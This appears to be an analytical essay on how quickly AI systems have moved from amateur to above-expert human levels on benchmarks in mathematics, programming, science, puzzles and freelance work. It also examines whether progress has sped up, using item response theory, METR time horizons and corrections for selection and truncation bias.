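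AI took two years to go from the level of the median Olympiad contestant to above the best one. Countries send their strongest pupils, so the median contestant is a strong amateur. Going from strong amateur to above the best human took about six years in Go and 15 to 24 years in chess. But starting from professional level, language models were hardly faster in programming than AlphaGo had been in Go a decade earlier. Programming took about a year and a half, and Go took between 19 months and two years.

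### From school competitions to research mathematics

Three kinds of evidence cover different parts of the range from weak mathematics students to the best mathematicians, and no single test covers all of it. The evidence for the lowest part comes from MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports how six university students did on 20 of the problems, with an hour to work and all calculations done by hand. A computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, or 90%. The other four got 13, 14, 15 and 18.

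The language models of March 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, far below all six students. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%. They called this impractical and expected progress to require new algorithms. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1.

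AI therefore went from the weakest student's score to above the medallist's in at most 42 months. It probably took less time, because AI was still far below 40% in March 2021. OpenAI's models went from 60.3%, just below the second-weakest student's score, to 94.8% in about four months, but other companies' models may have been ahead of GPT-4o at the start of that period.

The top of this range is not very high. With only 20 questions, each mistake lowers the score by five percentage points, and the medallist's two mistakes were slips in arithmetic. With more time, the medallist might well have got everything right. Passing 90% means that AI became more accurate than one very good student working quickly, which is a noticeably lower standard than passing the best human.

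The Olympiad itself is a harder test. Contestants are under 20 and write full proofs for six problems worth 42 points in all. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems for 28 points, the level of a silver medal. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) points out that the systems worked from problems written in the formal language Lean, whereas contestants read theirs in ordinary sentences.

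In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Dawn reported that about 10% of the human contestants won gold that year and five got full marks. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks, the first AI model to do so, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

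AI took 24 months to go from silver-medal level to matching the best contestants. The contest takes place once a year, so it can only measure crossing times in whole years. The maximum score is 42, so the contest can't show whether AI is better than the seven people who also got full marks.

Research problems do not have that ceiling. After the 2025 Olympiad, Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, thought AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open problems, according to the South China Morning Post. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

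Some of the results that followed settled questions that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades:

- Later in October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.
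- In November an OpenAI proof fixed the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method can do better. Human researchers had got the exponent down to about 2.37.
- In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar (December 2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

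The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, also fell in November to a proof made with AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. No mathematician has tried the same list, so there is no human percentage to compare this with. But many of the best mathematicians had tried the famous problems for years and failed, so on those problems AI has passed the best humans.

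If October 2026 is the end of the crossing, AI took 27 months to get from an Olympiad silver medal to results beyond the best mathematicians. It took at most five years and seven months to get there from the level of the weakest of the six students. This is probably the closest language models have come to a dated full crossing, but the estimate combines three different tests and assumes they measure the same skill. A real beginner would also score below 40% on MATH, so a full crossing would have started earlier.

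### Science questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a web search. Guessing gives 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the right field got 65%. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on average on each question.

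Most reports use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Choosing questions this way pushed the non-experts' score on the subset down to 21.9%, worse than guessing, and inflated the score of the experts who did the checking, which was 81.2%. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives both figures. OpenAI later recruited new experts, who got 69.7%. The fairest human scores to use are probably that 69.7% for experts and the 34% for non-experts on the full set.

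*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) collects the Diamond scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, got 28%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 got 36% in March 2023, just above the skilled non-experts. GPT-4 Turbo got 42% in November 2023, and GPT-4o got 49% in August 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1, higher than the score of the experts OpenAI had recruited.

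AI therefore took 18 months to get from the skilled non-expert to the average expert, or 22 months counting from GPT-3.5, which scored near chance. A figure of about 15 months is possible only if the count starts in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release. The end date is also slightly uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, lists o1-preview at only 50%, while OpenAI had reported 73.3%. But Epoch AI measured the finished o1, released in December 2024, at 76%, so using its results delays the end of the crossing by three months at most.

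The expert level is also an average over subjects, and no single person is an expert in all of them. o1's score is an average too, and its results ranged from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. There are no separate figures by subject for the recruited experts, but o1 may well have been behind the chemists when its average passed the experts' average. There is less doubt about later models, since Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Nobody has reported a best human's score, so we can't tell when AI passed the best human. Pooling many technical tests gives a similar pace, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI took 15 months to go from skilled generalist to expert.

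Models took much longer to cross the human range on MMLU, an older test of knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to astronomy. Ordinary crowd workers got 34.5%, and the test's makers estimated that experts would get 89.8%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3, from 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model that December, just above the estimate for experts. Models thus took about three and a half years to go from the average crowd worker's score to the estimated expert score.

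The last few points came slowly partly because about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 was already close to that limit. Still, even GPT-4's score came almost three years after GPT-3's, so not every crossing by language models has taken only months.

### Fast rises with one human level

Some of the steepest recent rises come from tests where we know only one human level.

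ARC-AGI-2 is a test made up of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*). Eighteen months later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

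The human standard here is that people in a test panel could solve every puzzle, though no one person had to solve them all. On the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, the average crowd worker got 77% while a panel got 98%. A model that reaches the panel's level has probably already passed the average person, but comparing models with the panel alone doesn't show when that happened.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small game-like environments and no instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and how to reach it. The score also depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

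That 100% came from a setup that suited OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). In eight months, AI got most of the way to the human level on the standard setup and all the way on the adapted one.

The designers of both tests chose tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so most of the rise took place below the level of ordinary people. Image classifiers similarly spent years getting to the level of an untrained person on ImageNet. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left the ARC tests out of its main analysis because including them and other tests of this type made the average person appear more capable than the experts, who had mostly taken difficult science tests.

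The Remote Labor Index starts from the opposite end, because it compares AI with working professionals. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21%.

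Equal skill could mean a score of about 50% on this scale, not 100%, so 41.3% does not mean a little under half way to human level. Suppose a second freelancer of equal skill did all the projects again. Judges would rate the new work at least as good as the old at least half the time, since neither freelancer has an advantage and ties count as successes. The score for equal skill might be lower than 50%, though, because the original work had already satisfied a client and the second freelancer's might not.

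By this reasoning, AI may be closer to the average professional than the score suggests. But an average can also hide failures that no professional would produce. We also don't know what an amateur would score, so we can't tell how long AI is taking to get from amateur to professional level. If amateurs would score about 2%, AI passed them around October 2025 and has spent a year between the two levels, but if they would score 20%, it passed them much more recently.

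### Which clock each case uses

The table gives the best available start and end dates for each case. Where a test has only one human level, the start date is the date of the first reported AI score.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Kind of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, then AtCoder | December 2024: international grandmaster | mid-2026: above twelve of the best programmers | about 1½ years | upper |
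| Informatics Olympiad | 2024: median contestant | August 2026: above the best contestant | 2 years | upper, among school pupils |
| Mathematical Olympiad, then research | July 2024: silver medallist | October 2026: beyond the best mathematicians | 27 months | upper |
| MATH | after March 2021: weakest of six students | September 2024: above one gold medallist | at most 42 months | neither |
| MMLU | 2020: average crowd worker | December 2023: estimated expert | about 3½ years | neither |
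| GPQA Diamond | March 2023: skilled non-expert | September 2024: average expert | 18 months | neither |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025: score of 3% | November 2026: score of 95.8% | 18 months | neither |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026: score under 1% | November 2026: 100% on the adapted setup | 8 months | neither |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025: score of 2.5% | not finished: 41.3% in November 2026 | 13 months so far | neither |

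None of the nine is a full crossing. Three are upper crossings, and the other six are neither. Only the times for ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index are clearly shorter than a year and a half. Both tests have a single human level, and one of the two periods has not ended yet.

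## Has AI progress sped up when it is measured on a fixed scale?

The nine language-model cases each have their own test, human groups and starting date, so their crossing times can't show whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2023. That comparison needs one scale that covers early models, late models and preferably people. Chess has one, the Elo rating. The closest equivalent for language models is a scale that combines the results of many tests.

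A single test can't serve as the fixed scale because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a much worse one both score 0%. Good models near 100% are also hard to tell apart. Differences between models are visible only in the middle of the range, and most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long-run trend.

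### How item response theory builds a scale

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tests together, from scores alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% on a question with a discrimination of 1, and 95% on a question with a discrimination of 3.

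This is the same curve as in the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. At a discrimination of 1, one unit of ability changes the odds as much as about 174 Elo points.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. If one model took an old test and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new test is, so models that took only one of them can be compared. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them on its main scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

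A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose three models come out a year apart, each two units better than the last. They take an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard test with a difficulty of 3, both with a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Second year | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Third year | 4 | 98% | 73% |

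Ability rose at a constant rate throughout, but progress seems to slow down on the easy test, where the gain falls from 38 points to 10, and to speed up on the hard test, where the gain grows from 22 points to 46.

The order of the models on such a scale is more trustworthy than the distances between them, which depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Stretching the top of the scale and changing the curve to match would fit the same scores equally well, but it would make steady progress look like acceleration. So "faster" here means that a model's odds of success on a typical question multiply more quickly than before, which is a sensible definition but not the only one.

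### Where people fall on the scale

In early 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people on this kind of scale by treating each human group as another model. It used the original scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which has much smaller numbers than the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, and entered published human scores on the others. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date and noted when the line reached each human group.

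| Human group | Position on the scale | Date AI reached it | Time since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 14 months |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 15 months |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | 29 months |

AI therefore took 29 months to go from the average human to the domain expert, and would take about 58 months to go from the average human to the top performer.

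These times can't show whether progress sped up, because the lab assumed a constant pace. The average human and the expert are 1.99 units apart, and so are the expert and the top performer. A straight line covers equal distances in equal times, so it had to give 29 months for both. If progress is speeding up, the line gets the individual dates wrong and predicts that AI will reach the top performer's level later than it actually will. At one and a half times the fitted pace, AI would go from expert to top performer in about 19 months, reaching that level around the end of 2026.

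The human positions are also rough, since most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer's position comes from two scores of 90%, one by the best player on a test called GeoBench and one by the Olympiad gold medallist who took the MATH test. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but that interval leaves out uncertainty about the top performer's position. An error of half a unit in that position would move the date by about seven months.

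The lab changed some of the labels in its September 2026 revision. It now classes the gold medallist as a domain expert, and the estimated expert score on MMLU as that of a top high-school student. The reclassified scores are a large part of the evidence for the upper two levels.

The projection already looks late for mathematics, where OpenAI's results of October 2026 surpassed the best mathematicians a year before the projected date. OpenAI's strongest model when the projection was made was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the trend line includes nothing from the year before those results.

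### Four scales instead of one

The revision replaced the single scale with four, because no single scale can fit people and AI at once. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. Each test-taker now has four abilities, and each test has a weight for each ability. The formula compares the weighted sum of the abilities with the test's difficulty. The revision was much better than the single scale at predicting scores that the lab had held back.

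The lab named each of the four abilities by looking at which tests depended on it most. The table gives the results as of the end of August 2026.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI compared with people | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | above the average human, around the skilled generalist | domain expert in spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
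| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | probably above every human group | none left |
| Agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, programming projects | just reaching the skilled generalist | committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering | reading and common-sense questions | below people, but only older models took the tests | none, for lack of data |

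The dates when AI passed people therefore differ by years from one ability to another. On the science scale, even the 2023 models scored above every human group. This scale rewards broad recall, which helps explain why AI passed experts sooner on it than in the earlier study, where it reached expert level only in 2025. On one set of chemistry questions, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Few chemists remember facts from every part of chemistry, and a model that does is not necessarily better at research.

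The results on the other scales depend heavily on the lab's assumptions. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and tests contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so many gaps, the same scores fit many different sets of abilities, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of four scales. The lab made the runs consistent by assuming that experts must be at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models will probably be better than the last.

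Even then, four of the ten runs place the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, people rank much lower on agentic tasks, so AI is about to pass every group. People also rank higher on fluid intelligence, where the best models are still below the average human. Both versions fit the scores equally well. Choosing one over the other moves the projected dates by a few months to several years, so the projections for 2027 and 2028 are poor forecasts of particular dates.

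The projections for fluid intelligence may also be out of date. ARC-AGI-2 is one of the tests that define that scale, and the average test-taker gets 60% on it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November, more than two months after the lab finished its analysis.

The lab extended each trend using its rate over a year and a half. It saw no sign of a slowdown, and on agentic tasks, improvement seemed faster in the latest releases. That is only an impression from a chart, but other researchers have tested the pace directly.

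### Did the line bend?

Constant progress on a fixed scale appears as a straight line over time, so a natural test for a change of pace is whether a line that bends fits the data better. Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures of capability: its own index, an index of mathematics tests, an index made from WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

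Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve always fits past data well, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted the curve to the early AI models, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. Several upward curves fit nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress switched from one steady pace to a faster one or has been speeding up all along.

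The result doesn't seem to depend on how Epoch AI counted the models. Companies now release models more often, which can by itself make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values between releases, and again with only the main numbered models from three companies. The broad conclusion stayed the same both times.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't been training for those conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

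Three of the four measures show a speed-up, but they overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The mathematics index uses tests such as FrontierMath and MATH, which Epoch AI's general index also uses. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

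### Task length as a scale

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It is the best-known measure of AI's pace, and it is easier to interpret than an ability score because its unit is hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

- METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times when they succeed.
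- An AI model attempts each task, usually six times.
- METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, the log of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equals α − β log₂ t. Here α is the model's ability and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. With α = 6 and β = 1, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the model would succeed on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

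On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR also chooses self-contained tasks with clear rules for success, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours of a professional's work. The people METR times are like new hires who don't know the project.

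METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Models released | Original tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 196 |
| from 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| from 2024 | 109 | 89 |

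The doubling time is shorter for recent models in both columns, so the new tasks didn't create the speed-up. They did make it look larger, and whether that is more accurate depends on which set of tasks is better. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 rose. The 196 days in the last column is based on a mix of the two sets, because METR did not retest the oldest models.

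In November 2026, METR updated the measure again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. On the logarithmic scale, the new pace is almost twice as fast.

The new figure is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024. These numbers fit a single speed-up around 2024 better than a continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, noted that Epoch AI's index also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024. It predicted that the pace would fall back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures show no sign of this so far.

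One reader of the essay pointed out that the speed-up looks different at a higher standard of reliability. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time hardly rose for a while after GPT-4, then rose quickly, and after o3 seemed to return to its earlier pace. If so, reasoning models brought a jump more than a lasting faster pace. A jump shortens only the crossings under way when it happens, while a lasting faster pace also shortens later ones. Epoch AI found both in its data, but the pattern at 80% reliability is a reason to trust the jump more than the faster pace.

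The estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at the current pace.

The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. In January METR had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for 5 of them. By May it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, and the trend continued, though models still did worse on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

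### Is each doubling equally hard?

A straight line on METR's chart means constant progress only if every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow any rising curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models could do it.

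The straight line was about right for most task lengths, but the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could have invalidated the claim of a speed-up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and by early 2025 the best models were near an hour. AI therefore passed through the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability could produce a large increase in the horizon, just when progress seemed to accelerate.

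But the speed-up still appears after this check. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart comes close to showing ability. The minutes are wrong for some GPT-4-era models, but the shape of the trend is about right. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

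They are more worried about tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the set. Nobody knows whether a 200-hour task is much harder for AI than a 100-hour one or about the same. As METR adds longer tasks, the horizon could jump or stall for reasons that have little to do with how fast models are improving.

### Work inside the companies

Results from real work suggest much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is not surprising, because real work is messier than a benchmark.

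AI might manage only tasks a thirtieth as long in real work as on benchmarks, but if that length doubled just as often, progress would be equally fast. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmarks implied. Four months at one company is too short a period to overturn the trend since 2023, but it is evidence that the trend may hold only for tidy tasks.

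By contrast, METR examined another company, Anthropic, from the inside and found that its progress had sped up (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this would be a second speed-up.

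Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The lower end of the interval would also be a fairly modest change. The second speed-up is therefore less certain than the first, which is based on public scores from many companies' models.

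### The last four years, and chess

Since 2022, AI progress on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check has probably sped up by a factor of about two, with the change coming in 2024. At double the pace, AI needs half as long to get from one human level to another on the same scale. Crossings within the language-model period therefore seem to have shortened partly because progress sped up, and not just because of which tests people chose to compare. There is much less evidence either way for skills that are harder to check.

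These measurements start too late to cover chess or Go. METR's series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, and Epoch AI's index starts in March 2022, nine months before AI reached the Policy Lab's average human level. Neither scale therefore includes an earlier crossing to compare with the recent ones.

More data wouldn't solve the problem. Item response theory can connect two systems only through tests they share, and Deep Blue has no exam results. A modern language model could in principle serve as the link, because it can both play chess and answer exam questions. But the single-scale method assumes that one ability explains all the results. It would give Deep Blue a very high ability based on its chess, and so predict excellent scores in chemistry, even though Deep Blue could not read the questions.

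Human working time doesn't help either. A chess game under a given time limit takes a beginner about as long as it takes a champion, so its length doesn't measure how well someone plays.

Chess has its own fixed scale, and progress on it slowed. The best machines gained about 55 Elo points a year between MacHack VI in the mid-1960s and Deep Thought in 1988. From Deep Thought to Rybka in 2006, they gained fewer than 20 a year, with ratings converted to the international scale. The second figure is somewhat too low, because Rybka ran on an ordinary home computer. Still, chess programs seem to have improved more slowly as they approached the best humans, whereas language models have improved faster since 2024. Neither scale can measure how much faster language models have improved than chess programs.

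## Could the choice and reporting of tests produce the trend by themselves?

No scale covers both chess programs and language models, so the claim that AI now crosses the human range faster rests largely on lists of crossing times and charts of benchmarks. If the people who compile them tend to pick recent crossings that were quick, or measure recent crossings in ways that make them look quick, crossing times will seem to fall even if they haven't.

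### Crossings that haven't finished

A list of crossing times leaves out every crossing that hadn't finished when someone compiled it. This omission, which statisticians call truncation, removes the slowest crossings, and it removes more of them from groups of crossings that began more recently.

Suppose crossing times have always been spread evenly between 2 and 50 years, with an average of 26. In 2026 somebody lists all the finished crossings by the year they began.

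| Year the crossing began | Longest time that can appear | Share finished by 2026 | Average time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 50 years | 100% | 26 years |
| 2000 | 26 years | 50% | 14 years |
| 2015 | 11 years | 19% | 6.5 years |
| 2022 | 4 years | 4% | 3 years |

The average falls from 26 years to 3, even though AI crosses the human range just as fast as before. If a few crossings took less than a year, the newest entries would average a few months. So truncation alone can reduce the average from decades to months. It certainly affects the nine language-model cases, because the earliest starts in 2020, so none could have taken more than about six years.

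Sorting by end date creates the opposite error, making crossings seem to get longer. Suppose the first crossings began in 1950 and equally many began every year after that. Crossings that ended in 1960 took at most ten years, so they average 6. Those that ended in 1980 average 16, and those that ended in 2000 or later average 26. This error is small for the three board games because their crossings all ended in 1994 or later. In the example, the average rises only from 23 years for crossings that ended in 1994 to 26 for those that ended in 2017.

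A surge of new tests can reverse the error again. If ten times as many crossings began each year from 2015 on, those that ended in 2026 would have taken about 14 years on average, compared with 26 for those that ended in 2014, because only the quick crossings from the surge would have finished by 2026.

A fair comparison uses the share of crossings that finished within a fixed time, such as ten years. In the example, that share is 17% for crossings that began in 1960, 2000 or 2015, which correctly shows no change. This measure has to leave out crossings that began less than ten years ago, and it requires a list of every crossing that has begun, including those still under way. Nobody seems to have such a list going back to the 1950s.

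The closest thing for recent years is *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), which covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. On 27 of them, at least one model had scored above 80% by August 2025. Of the other 25, fifteen dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older tests about video.

Almost none of the tests from 2020 to 2023 were still unsolved, though many should have been if truncation were the whole explanation. This is evidence that AI does solve recent tests quickly. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies choose which tests to report and have little reason to adopt one that every model keeps failing. The tests that take longest to solve may therefore never have been included in the list. A score of 80% also does not correspond to a human level of skill.

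### The chart of falling benchmarks

Many people know the speed-up from a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The paper claims that AI used to take decades to surpass human scores on benchmarks and now routinely takes a few years. The chart has a line for each test, from MNIST (reading handwritten digits) to GLUE and SuperGLUE (collections of language tasks). Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* added newer tests in 2023. Our World in Data still has a version online, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, with data that end in 2023. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a similar chart in the International AI Safety Report.

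Even the size of the trend is uncertain. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a tool for the Dynabench platform, reports that MNIST, ImageNet and the speech test Switchboard lasted "several years" rather than decades, while GLUE, SuperGLUE and the reading test SQuAD lasted about a year.

The lines show the time from a test's release to the human baseline. For a score X, the chart plots

(X − human score) / |starting score − human score|

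where the starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. Every line therefore begins at −1 and reaches 0 when AI matches the human baseline, however large the gap was. If AI starts at 80% and people score 85%, a gain of five points takes the line all the way. If AI starts at 20% and people score 90%, the same gain takes it one fourteenth of the way.

The steepness of the lines means little for another reason. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so speed-ups in their slopes tell us nothing real. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* makes the same point about MMLU, where nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%. The date when a line reaches the human baseline doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on where AI started.

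How long a test lasts depends on how far above the best machine it is set. Chess programs gained 45 Elo points a year between 1966 and 1988. At that rate, they would have taken ten years to pass a test set 450 points above the best program, and two years to pass one set 90 points above it. If designers had moved from the first kind of test to the second, programs would have passed chess benchmarks five times as fast without improving any faster.

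Test designers have a reason to aim just beyond current systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which a question separates the best AI systems most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability. As AI improves, useful tests therefore have to start at a higher level of skill.

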